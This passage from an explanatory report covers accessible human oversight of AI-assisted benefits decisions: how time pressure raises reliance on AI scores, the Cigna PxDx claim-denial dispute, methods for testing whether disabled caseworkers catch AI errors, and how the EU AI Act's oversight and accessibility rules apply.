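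The 2.28 ratio is only a rough guide to case review, because participants were operating programs rather than weighing evidence. The whole blind and low-vision group worked over a remote connection, while five of the sighted participants sat at the laptop. The researchers also ended tasks after about eight minutes, which cut off the slowest attempts, and times varied widely within each group. The ratio suggests that "twice as long" is not an exaggeration, but an office would get a better estimate by timing its own caseworkers on its own files.

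| Reading time compared with the sighted colleague | Minutes per claim | Claims in 420 minutes | Evidence read within the six-minute target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 | 84 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 7 | 60 | 83% |
| 2 times | 9 | 46 | 62.5% |
| 2.28 times | 10.1 | 41 | 55% |

The extra time depends on the tools as well as the person. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), screen reader users attempted unfamiliar computer tasks under a 20-minute limit. With their usual tools, including search engines and chatbots, they finished an average of 0.5 of two tasks, and three people stopped early because of the growing pressure. With a tool that guided them through the steps, they finished an average of 1.5. Caseworkers know their software much better, so they would gain less, but a well-built screen can still move someone up a row or two in the table.

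### Time pressure and reliance on AI

When a caseworker cannot read everything, the AI's score is the quickest substitute. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied reliance on AI under time pressure using logic puzzles in which online volunteers chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

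In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw no timers. The others saw a clock for the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero but had no other effect. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Those with timers also spent less time on each puzzle, 41 seconds instead of 76. So a countdown that WCAG would probably allow can still change how people decide.

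Average accuracy fell only slightly with timers, from 77% to 74%, presumably because following the AI was quick and often right. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the rise in over-reliance. Over-reliance rose less among people who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, from 36% without timers to 44% with them.

In the other experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on recommendations shown at the start was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant increase. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep up the same pace without one, which probably made any effect of the timers harder to detect. If caseworkers do the same, removing the time target for one difficult claim may not slow them down.

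In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

The researchers looked for cases in which someone moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), equally often with and without the countdown. But the final estimates in these cases were further off with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, people also moved further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown. On a scale from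 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

The error sizes come from only 19 cases in each condition, so they are at most suggestive. Some people may also have changed their minds between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI. Overall, estimates were more accurate with the AI, including under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases, not from a ten-second clock. A quota also creates pressure through the number of cases, so experiments with countdowns may overestimate or underestimate its effect.

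Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link as robust enough to validate a new measure of reliance against it. Its 40 participants had either one hour or four hours for coding tasks, on the reasoning that a sound measure should show more reliance in the one-hour group. Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed and cite a study in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

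Part of the disagreement may be due to when people run out of time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had already given an answer usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider it in light of the AI's advice. Perhaps people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. That would be another reason to let caseworkers record a provisional decision before the 0.82 appears, although doing so would not help someone who hasn't had time to read the letter.

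*Counting the Bandages* (2026) links missed errors to the unread parts of a file. In its experiment on checking drafts with wrong figures, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 that let the error through had never looked at such a line. Too much trust in the draft saved 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes of later work. This is because an extra 0.225 errors per draft got through, and each was assumed in the experiment's prompt to take 600 minutes to put right. On these figures, checking too little saves time overall only if an error takes less than about 95 minutes to put right, and an appeal over a wrongly held payment could easily take longer.

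### What happens when real reviewers have very little time

*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners' ordinary work. The research found that examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Los Angeles has a similar problem with default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at the county's Superior Court spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, checking over a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Law students who applied the research team's written guidelines to the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes.

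The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Defects in 4% should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The team did not compare the attorneys with slower ones, so the audit can't show that haste caused these errors. The court had no AI advice, so the errors occurred in hurried review by humans alone.

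A far more extreme case is PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compares a patient's diagnosis with the test or procedure on the bill. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of it in 2023. When the diagnosis and procedure did not match an approved list, the system flagged the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on it. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

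One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if the doctor did nothing else for 40 seven-hour days, that allows about eight seconds per claim. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, but former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records at all. More time alone would therefore not have been enough. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

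Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company says that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims, and that it only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. Cigna also said that each mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, in groups of no more than 50, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

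The 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to look at, so it does not show how long doctors spent on the others. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for human oversight, because software proposed a denial and a doctor's approval was supposed to be the safeguard.

The dispute is still in court. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee questioned Cigna about the system in 2023, and patients filed a class action in California that July. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims and let others proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he dismissed some claims because they were filed too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing. By August 2026 the case had two named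 plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

### Why a shortage of time is not a disability

Time pressure is a working condition that affects everyone under the same quota and ends when the office changes the quota, whereas a blind caseworker is blind whatever the workload. The result for the claimant can still be the same. A caseworker who cannot open the arrears letter and one who has no time to open it both decide without it, and the record shows a completed review in either case.

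Inaccessible documents and heavy workloads need different repairs. Converting an image of a letter to text does not help a sighted caseworker with 30 seconds left, and a lower quota does not help a blind caseworker read the image. The law also treats the two problems differently, since a duty to accommodate an employee depends on disability, not on a heavy workload. But the problems can combine. If a quota leaves a sighted caseworker one spare minute per claim and a blind colleague three minutes short, pressure that is only uncomfortable for most of the team can make proper review impossible for one member.

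### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a smaller quota. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer at each level of risk, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* also includes a cap per shift. In the team of ten, reducing the blind caseworker's quota from 70 claims to 46 leaves 24 for the nine others, or at most three extra claims each. At five minutes per claim, this adds 120 minutes of work a day across the nine. Covering the claims would be much harder in an office of two, where the employer might have to hire someone or let claimants wait. The smaller quota may also disadvantage the caseworker if managers still compare everyone's totals or use them to decide promotions.

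The office has to extend the time limit on each claim and reduce the daily quota together. If it only cut the quota to 46, a caseworker would still feel rushed by the six-minute timer, and if it only extended the timer to nine minutes, they would have to work into the evening to meet the quota. W3C mentions double time on a test as an example of a third party adjusting a limit, and the office could similarly allow 12 minutes per claim. That is simple to administer, but it reduces the day to 35 claims and gives a one-page file the same allowance as a blurred 20-page scan. A daily pool of extra minutes would waste less time, although the caseworker would have to keep track of it.

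Sorting claims by risk reduces everyone's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people still review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high in impact. For the benefits office, this could mean automatically releasing small payments despite a weak AI flag and checking some of them later. Some wrong payments would go out, and recovering money from people on benefits can cause hardship. Automatically holding payments would be much worse, because each error would harm the claimant. The office also should not treat a high score as proof that a claim is safe to decide without a person, since the 0.82 score was high but wrong.

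Skipping review also requires evidence that it is safe. The rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* is to audit about 3/q cases of the kind to be skipped and find no errors, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of 2%, that means 150 audits without an error, which take twelve and a half hours at five minutes each. If the true error rate were 2%, 150 cases in a row would be free of errors only about 5% of the time. Once the easy claims skip review, the remaining ones will take longer on average, so the office has to recalculate the quota.

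The last option is to give caseworkers less to read, for example by summarising files, but the evidence for summaries is poor. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing. A summary of the benefits file could also leave out the arrears.

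Quotations from the file, linked to their source pages, look more promising. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case to check court files, half of them with an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the evidence for it. The students with the assistant were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They saved the most time where the facts were scattered over many pages. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. When time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. That is tolerable in an experiment, but in an office it would approve requirements that a slow reader had not finished checking.

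The study was not about disabled reviewers. Still, quoted text with a link should suit a screen reader much better than yellow highlighting on a scanned page, and screen reader users lose the most time searching through many pages. This approach requires software and staff time to check that it quotes the right passages, and caseworkers may stop looking beyond the quotations. If quotations cut the blind caseworker's eight minutes of reading by 30%, which nobody has tested, a claim would take 6.6 minutes and the caseworker could finish 63 a day, still short of the quota of 70.

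## Testing whether a review screen works for the people who use it

Even if the benefits office now has a readable payslip, a text explanation, working buttons and a longer time limit, it still has to find out whether a caseworker who uses a screen reader, a magnifier or a switch catches the AI's mistakes. It can run an automated checker, hire an expert to audit the screen, watch disabled caseworkers do set tasks, or plant errors among the claims, though each method misses something that another can find.

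No published study seems to have tested disabled professionals with seeded errors. Evidence on checkers and audits comes mostly from ordinary websites, evidence on task tests from blind web users, and evidence on seeded errors from reviewers in general.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker loads a page and applies fixed rules to it, such as "every button needs a name". It is fast enough that a developer can run it after every change to the software. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites estimates that these checkers reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures.

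Part of that range comes from different ways of counting. Deque, which makes the checker axe-core, reports in *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* that automated tests found problems under 16 of the 50 level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1, or 32%. The 57% figure, from Deque's *automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues*, is a share of individual problems, so a fault that occurs on every page counts many times. Roselli (2022), in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, reproduces a critic's calculation that the 57% falls to about 31% without criterion 4.1.1, a rule about errors in code that WCAG has since removed.

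Automated accessibility checkers miss some problems that matter on a review screen. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing checkers on elements from 54 real web pages and found that they caught almost none of the faults in "cues and feedback", a category that includes colour-only signals, error messages and status messages. A missing "Override recorded" message belongs in that category. *ScreenAudit* (2025) cites research in which blind and partially sighted people encountered 40 types of problem on mobile sites and apps, of which automated checkers detected four.

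An AI agent needs more than the ability to operate a page to test its accessibility well. Two general-purpose web agents found on average only 22% and 36% of the 107 faults that human annotators had identified. The InterA11y agent, which has accessibility-testing tools that press keys, open controls and read the output of a simulated screen reader, found 79%, and about 93% of the faults it reported were real. With the cheapest model, checking one element against one criterion cost less than one US cent. However, InterA11y found only half of the faults in cues and feedback, and 53% of those in keyboard use and focus.

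In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), Mishra, Karthik and colleagues compared their own agents with expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms. The agents found 86% of the 78 problems in the audit reports, and axe-core found 36%. The agents also reported roughly 50 problems that the auditors had not listed. Some of these may be real, because a page can fail a criterion that the auditor did not mention. The agents had no procedure for checking status messages.

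Both teams tested saved copies of web pages, which cannot reproduce everything a live server does. A review screen requires a login, and the server sends the confirmation of an override, so the office would have to give such an agent a working test copy of the system.

### Expert audits

In an expert audit, a specialist checks the screen against the criteria by hand and with assistive technology. W3C publishes a method for this called WCAG-EM. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, the auditor defines the scope, explores the site, picks a representative sample of pages, audits it and reports the findings. Version 2.0, from July 2026, extends the method to digital products in general. For the benefits screen, the sample should follow one claim from the queue to a reversed decision. It should include states that are easy to miss, such as the open override form, an error message and the warning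 before a timeout.

Experts make mistakes too. Power and colleagues describe a study in which 22 expert and 27 non-expert evaluators checked pages against WCAG 2.0. The evaluators did not reach 80% agreement about whether a page had a problem on half of the criteria. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false.

Evaluators seem to agree more when the questions are narrow. When Zhong and colleagues' annotators judged one highlighted element at a time against one criterion, they disagreed on only 14 of 211 elements. The office could ask its auditor specific questions, such as "Does the screen reader announce the result after Submit?", and have a second auditor repeat the checks on the decision controls.

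Even a faultless audit can't show whether caseworkers can do their work on the screen, because the auditor is not a caseworker. An auditor can confirm that the letter has a text version, but not that a caseworker can find the sentence about arrears in the time allowed. A supplier's conformance report has the same limit, even if it is honest.

### A task test for the benefits screen

For a task test, the office needs a working copy of the review screen filled with invented claimants. Disabled caseworkers use their own assistive technology with their own settings, after the normal training and without a guided tour. They open the claim with the 0.82 score and do four things:

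| Task | What counts as success | A failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Find the document that contradicts the flag | Names the letter and explains that the May payment includes three months' arrears | "The file doesn't explain it" |
| State why the AI scored the claim high | Names irregular income as the main factor, then the address change and the missing payslip | Reads out the score but gives no reason |
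| Override the AI | Releases the payment, records a reason and knows that both went through | Presses Submit again because the screen reader announced nothing |
| Undo the decision | Reopens the claim before any money goes out | Cannot find the claim after it leaves the queue |

The caseworker has to complete all four tasks within the time limit they have at work, which is six minutes or a longer limit the office has agreed to as an accommodation. The tester notes what the caseworker has finished by then but lets them continue, to see whether they just need more time, such as eight minutes, or can't find the letter at all.

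The test also needs a claim that the AI flagged correctly and whose file contains nothing to contradict the flag. Otherwise a caseworker could pass by assuming that there is always an innocent explanation. Caseworkers should answer that there is no explanation only when that is true. Comparing the two kinds of claim matters especially for blind caseworkers, because the blind participants in Bigham, Lin and Savage's study often confused inaccessible answers with absent ones, according to A11y Paradise.

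Some of Bigham's blind participants reached inaccessible content by reading the page's source code or running OCR. If a caseworker finds the letter that way, the tester should record a fault in the screen even though the answer was correct, because a less technical colleague would have failed.

Power and colleagues asked their participants to talk through what they were doing and to rate each problem on a four-point scale from cosmetic to catastrophic. This works well in an untimed first round, but in the timed round, talking would compete with the screen reader's speech. The tester should not treat repeated steps as a sign of confusion, since blind users often retrace their steps to check that an action worked, as *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) also reports.

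A small office may have only one disabled caseworker, or none yet. It can recruit experienced assistive technology users from outside, who will find unlabelled buttons and lost keyboard focus but may not know what arrears on a payslip mean. Testing with them shows a lot about whether the controls work, but little about whether caseworkers can use the screen to judge a case.

The main weakness of a task test is that it tells people what to look for. A caseworker who finds a contradicting letter when asked to look for one may never open it during ordinary work, with a high score on screen and 30 claims waiting.

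### Seeded errors

Seeded errors remove that hint, because they arrive in the normal queue and the caseworker does not know which claims are invented. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar method in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

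Reviewers in general can do badly on such tests. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some errors that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. A benefits test should therefore include both subtle and glaring errors, and score the decision the caseworker records rather than the doubts they mention.

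The seeded files have to be as hard to read as real ones. If the test team types the claimant's letter as clean text while real letters arrive as phone photos, a blind caseworker will do better in the test than at work. The files also must not reveal that they are seeded. A sighted caseworker may overlook a file name like "seed_04.pdf", but a screen reader will read it aloud.

Some errors should go in the opposite direction, with a low score on a claim that is wrong. If the office uses an AI model to describe scanned documents, it should seed errors in the descriptions too, such as leaving out the arrears line.

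If half the claims in a seeded test are wrong, caseworkers soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in a normal week. A simple count of misses also gives each one equal weight, although wrongly holding a family's rent money is worse than delaying a small correction. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and error detection is only one way to do that.

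### Measuring detection and caution

The share of errors a caseworker catches is not enough on its own to show that a review screen works, because someone who overrides every AI output catches every error but is useless as a reviewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

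*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. The hit rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they override. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong the AI is, and that the reviewer overrides the AI whenever this impression passes a personal threshold. Wrong outputs usually give a stronger impression than correct ones, but some correct outputs seem more wrong than some outputs that are actually wrong.

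If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and a higher d′ means that they can tell them apart better.

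*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) calculates the position of the threshold separately, as c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. The reviewer is reluctant to override when c is positive and overrides readily when it is negative.

Suppose mouse users and screen reader users in several benefits offices each review 100 seeded errors and 100 correct outputs. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical group for comparison.

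| Group | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse users | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Screen reader users | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Reluctant group | 60 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2.58 | 1.04 |

For the mouse users, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. For the screen reader users, it is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. The reluctant group catches no more errors than the screen reader users, but it hardly ever overrides a correct output. Its members can tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as the mouse users can, but they demand more evidence before overriding. They may need reassurance that an override won't count against them. The screen reader users have more trouble telling wrong outputs from correct ones, so encouraging them to override more often would mostly reduce missed errors at the expense of more false alarms.

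Their c of 0.51 also shows some reluctance, but the same problem may cause it, because a caseworker who can't read the letter has little reason to reject the AI's score.

This difference would barely show in overall accuracy. If 5% of the AI's outputs in real use are wrong, the mouse users decide 90% of cases correctly and the screen reader users 88.5%, even though the screen reader users miss four times as many of the AI's errors.

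An interface can also shift people's decision threshold without affecting their accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI recommendation, some explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation, and some had no help. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people without AI. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Knowledge of the task improved d′ but did not prevent the shift in threshold. If two versions of a benefits screen differed in this way, reviewers might make the same number of mistakes with each, but wrongly hold more payments with one and wrongly release more with the other.

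### Finding the cause of a low score

A d′ of 1.53 could have causes other than the screen. The screen reader users might be newer to the job, or their training might have relied on screenshots.

The best way to separate the screen's effect from the person's is to test the same people on two versions. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) tested 15 screen reader users on three versions of a shopping site, in varying orders. The office could have each screen reader user review half of the seeded claims on the normal screen and half with the same evidence as carefully checked text. Half of the group would start with each version, and the claims would swap versions between the two halves, so that neither practice nor an easy set of claims could favour one version. If the users catch 85 of 100 errors with the checked text and still raise 10 false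 alarms, their d′ rises from 1.53 to 2.32, and the normal screen causes much of the gap. If they still catch 60, the cause is probably something else.

After a miss, the tester can easily check whether the caseworker needs training by reading out the sentence about arrears and asking whether the flag was right. A caseworker who immediately answers "no, that's back pay" knows the rules but lacked the evidence. One who still wants to hold the payment needs training, which must also be accessible.

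The time limit needs a separate check, because even a perfect screen doesn't help someone who has time to read only a third of the file. *Counting the Bandages* shows the effect of limiting how much a reviewer can check, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked drafts with one wrong figure each, such as a year-to-date total in place of the figure for the period. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not improve at the same rate, but the office can repeat some of its claims without a time limit. If the screen reader users then catch as many errors as the mouse users, the limit is too short for them, perhaps because the screen makes them search for things.

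Records of which documents a caseworker opened are useful but easy to misread. A blind caseworker may open a letter, hear the screen reader say "image", and close it without being able to read it. The log would show only that they opened it.

If the false alarm rate is also very low, the office should ask caseworkers what happens to those who override the system. The EDPS report describes a system in Poland that sorted jobseekers into three groups. Employment advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above, a problem that changing the screen would not have fixed.

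### What a few participants can show

Even 100 seeded errors leave considerable uncertainty. If 60 of 100 are caught and the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is 50% to 69%. With 6 of 10, it is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to tell an excellent reviewer from a poor one. Worledge and colleagues had this problem in their study of court files, where defects were so rare that some apparent changes in the number people caught depended on one or two cases.

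Decisions by the same person are not independent. Suppose five screen reader users review 20 seeded errors each and catch 60 in total. Each person might have caught 12, or four might have caught 15 each and the fifth none. The first pattern suggests a problem that affects the whole group, while the second suggests that one person's screen reader, or perhaps braille display, does not work with the software at all. An office should therefore look at each person's results before it calculates a group score. It also shouldn't generalise from five screen reader users to people who use switches or magnifiers.

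Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which the formula fails because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, and no false alarms out of ten become 0.5 out of 11, which gives a d′ of about 3.4. A perfect result on 100 cases of each kind gives about 5.2. The difference comes only from the number of cases, so an office should not compare the d′ from a ten-case test with the d′ from a hundred-case test.

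Testing with a few people is much better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. If one voice control user says "click Override" and nothing happens, the office has found a defect and can start fixing it without waiting for statistics.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests, in which people oversee a system for a set time and researchers measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Checklists are much simpler for auditors, cost little, and can follow the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act closely. The paper's sample items include whether overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much and whether there is a stop button.

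An organisation can meet every requirement on a checklist while its oversight fails. The researchers add that nobody can write a complete list, since requirements could cover anything from an overseer's skills to the length of a shift. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Empirical tests provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need time, money and people who know how to run studies, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

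Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist does not give a clear result. That is not enough for disabled reviewers, because the answer to "Is there a stop button?" can be a clear yes even if a switch user cannot reach the button. For these reviewers, a checklist is more useful for deciding what to test. A draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so empirical tests may become more common.

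The most useful checklist so far comes from the EDPS, which published it in May 2026 as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Several of its items are really instructions to run a test:

- Carry out usability and accessibility testing with representative operators, and note unexpected reactions.
- Measure operators' average reaction time.
- Set a maximum workload for each shift.
- Regularly inject anomalies, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.
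- Periodically test how operators decide without the system's support.

The checklist allows injected anomalies only where they neither harm operators' performance nor affect individuals. In the benefits office, that means using invented claimants and making sure the test cases cannot trigger real payments. The EDPS states that the checklist is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool", so ticking every item does not show that an institution complies with the law.

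The EDPS explains the reasoning behind these items in its 2025 report. It argues that adding a person to a process is unlikely to prevent harm by itself, and that weak interfaces often leave people unable to override a system in practice. It also argues that attention fades when failures are rare, which is the reason for the injected anomalies. The EDPS recommends auditing people's working conditions as well as the software. One example in the report is Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, whose ratings police officers followed in 95% of cases. That figure alone can't show whether the officers were careless or the system was usually right, but seeded errors could help answer that question.

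Accessibility testing and injected anomalies are separate items on the checklist. An institution could tick both by watching one blind operator complete a task and injecting anomalies only into sighted operators' queues, but it would still not know whether the blind operator catches errors. The office should combine the two by seeding errors while caseworkers use their own assistive technology. It should also report reaction times separately for each way of working and interpret them carefully. A fast response is vital for an emergency stop, but in a benefits claim it may mean the caseworker did not read the letter.

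### Whether the tests are worth the cost

Seeding adds little to a caseworker's workload if the office spreads it out. At two seeded claims a week, a blind caseworker would review about 100 in a year. These would take 15 hours at nine minutes each and make up less than 1% of the claims the caseworker handles. To measure false alarms, a colleague could recheck 100 ordinary claims to confirm that the AI was right about them, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. Preparing the invented files would probably take longer. At an hour each, 100 files would take 100 hours, though the whole team can use the same set. These figures are illustrative. Because seeding at this rate takes a year, the task test should come first to catch the obvious faults.

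Without testing, an agency has to guess how well its reviewers correct errors, and its plans for AI-assisted review can depend on that guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find errors in the main US food benefit programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI had flagged, reviewing only the flagged cases was enough for 17 jurisdictions to reach the study's target. When they corrected 100%, 21 jurisdictions reached it. Failed corrections still took up review time. The simulation assumed these correction rates, and a seeded-error test is one way for an agency to measure its own.

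Langer and colleagues also worry that results may not transfer between settings, but this applies to some findings more than others. An Override button with no accessible name fails for voice control users in every office that installs the software, so one test by the supplier can benefit all of them. A catch rate, whether 60% or something better, depends on the particular files, staff, time limits and AI errors in the test, so another office can't assume it will get the same result.

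Automated checks can run at every release, and an expert audit and a task test can follow any substantial change to the screen. The office then plants errors in its own queue and starts a new count whenever the AI model, the type of document or the time limit changes. After a screen reader update, the office only needs to repeat the task test, unless that test turns up a problem. An office with a single blind caseworker cannot get a precise d′ for screen reader users in general, but it can learn whether that caseworker can find the letter, reject the score and get the payment out on time.

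## European Union rules on accessible human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and accessibility, but no provision plainly gives a disabled reviewer the right to a usable review screen. Whether the benefits caseworker has that right depends on how Articles 14, 16(l) and 26 interact, and on older directives about websites, consumer products and employment. No court or regulator seems to have decided the question, so the answer has to come from the legal texts and from how lawyers and disability organisations interpret them. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no evidence of how they work in practice for disabled reviewers.

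### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

All three articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including helping public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as another example. The benefits office's scoring system and a private lender's system for assessing loan applicants are therefore likely to count as high-risk.

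A system stays on the Act's high-risk list even if a caseworker checks every score. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission explains that human involvement does not affect the classification. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, such as systems that score claimants on their income and changes of address.

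The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex I systems, which are products or safety components that other EU product laws already regulate, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

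If an Annex III system is already in use before 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. If the benefits office and the lender both bought their systems in 2025 and never redesigned them, the office's caseworkers would have the Act's protection by August 2030, but the lender's staff might never have it.

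### How the provisions fit together

Article 14 requires the provider to design and build the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable the five abilities listed in Article 14(4). The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to this article.

The specific people assigned to oversight must have those abilities. If the benefits office assigns a blind caseworker to oversight, a system that only sighted people can operate arguably fails Article 14 in that office. The provider could reply that the article requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that it can't know in advance whom each customer will employ. That reply is weak for a missing button name, which the provider could have foreseen and fixed with almost no effort, but stronger for an unusual combination of disability and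 equipment.

Article 16(l) requires the provider to ensure that the system meets accessibility requirements in accordance with EU directives 2016/2102 and 2019/882 (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16 Obligations of Providers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Article 16(a) separately requires compliance with Article 14 and the other design requirements, so a provider could satisfy one point and breach the other.

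Recital 80 explains the purpose of the accessibility duty. A recital is an introductory paragraph that courts use to interpret a law, but it creates no duty of its own. Recital 80 refers to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and calls for universal design. Under the recital, providers should ensure accessibility "by design", which means including a text version of the explanation chart from the start, for example, rather than adding one after a caseworker complains.

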